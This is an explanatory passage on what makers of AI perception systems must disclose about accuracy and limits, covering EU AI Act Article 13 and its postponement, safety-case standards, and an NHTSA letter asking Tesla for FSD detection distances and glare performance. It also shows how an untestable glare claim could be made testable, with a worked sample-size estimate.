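The European Union's AI Act requires something close to a detection statement. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, the instructions for a high-risk AI system must state its expected accuracy, the metrics used to measure it, and any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. When appropriate, they must also describe how well the system works for specific groups of people.

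If this article applied to SMIRK, its developers would probably have to disclose the problem with people at the edge of the picture. But the article doesn't explicitly require a margin of error or a list of untested cases. The words "when appropriate" also leave it unclear whether the developers would have to report the road worker's results separately.

The European Union postponed these duties in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because the technical standards were late. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education. For systems built into products covered by Section A of the Act's Annex I, the date is 2 August 2028.

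Cars have their own approval rules, so a carmaker shouldn't assume Article 13 applies to it directly. The maker of a driverless depot cart may also have to look outside Article 13 for its requirements, because the new law moved machinery out of Section A, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains.

Some standards rely on safety cases instead. Bloomfield and colleagues list UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, among those that set broad objectives and call for a structured safety case. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* predicts that developers will need a similar argument for ISO's document on AI in road vehicles, now called ISO/PAS 8800. An assessor can find the system's limits in the safety case, but a driver learns of them only if they also appear in the manual or on the dashboard.

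In a July 2026 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for more detail than Article 13 requires, including the maximum distances at which FSD detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. Tesla must also list the conditions in which FSD recognises poor visibility and keeps driving, those in which it hands control to the driver, and those it can't recognise. Where Tesla has no measurements or comparable test data, it must explain how it expects performance to differ and why, which separates results from predictions.

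Two of these requests are hard to answer as written. A "maximum detection distance" needs a success rate. Beyond 80 metres, for example, SMIRK's detector still finds the boy in most images but misses him in about a quarter of them. And Tesla can list the conditions that FSD doesn't recognise only after discovering them by other means, such as tests or crashes.

### A public claim about glare

NHTSA's March 2026 summary also describes a claim Tesla made on an April 2025 earnings call. Tesla said it had developed a "direct photon-counting" capability that eliminates the degradation its camera-based system experiences in glare.

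A tester couldn't check this claim as NHTSA summarises it. NHTSA didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, so a car that failed in glare might not have had the update. The claim also doesn't specify an object, a distance or a detection rate. And because "eliminates" allows no drop in performance, no number of successful tests could prove the claim.

A version that she could check might read:

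> On cars with hardware version X and software version Y or later, FSD detects a stationary car 100 metres ahead. When the sun is within 10 degrees of that car, FSD's detection rate is at most 1 percentage point lower than without glare.

Suppose the detection rate without glare is 99%, and glare makes no difference. The tester would need about 1,200 approaches with glare and 1,200 without to have an 80% chance of confirming the statement with 95% confidence. She would also need Tesla to fill in X and Y, both of which NHTSA requested in its letter.
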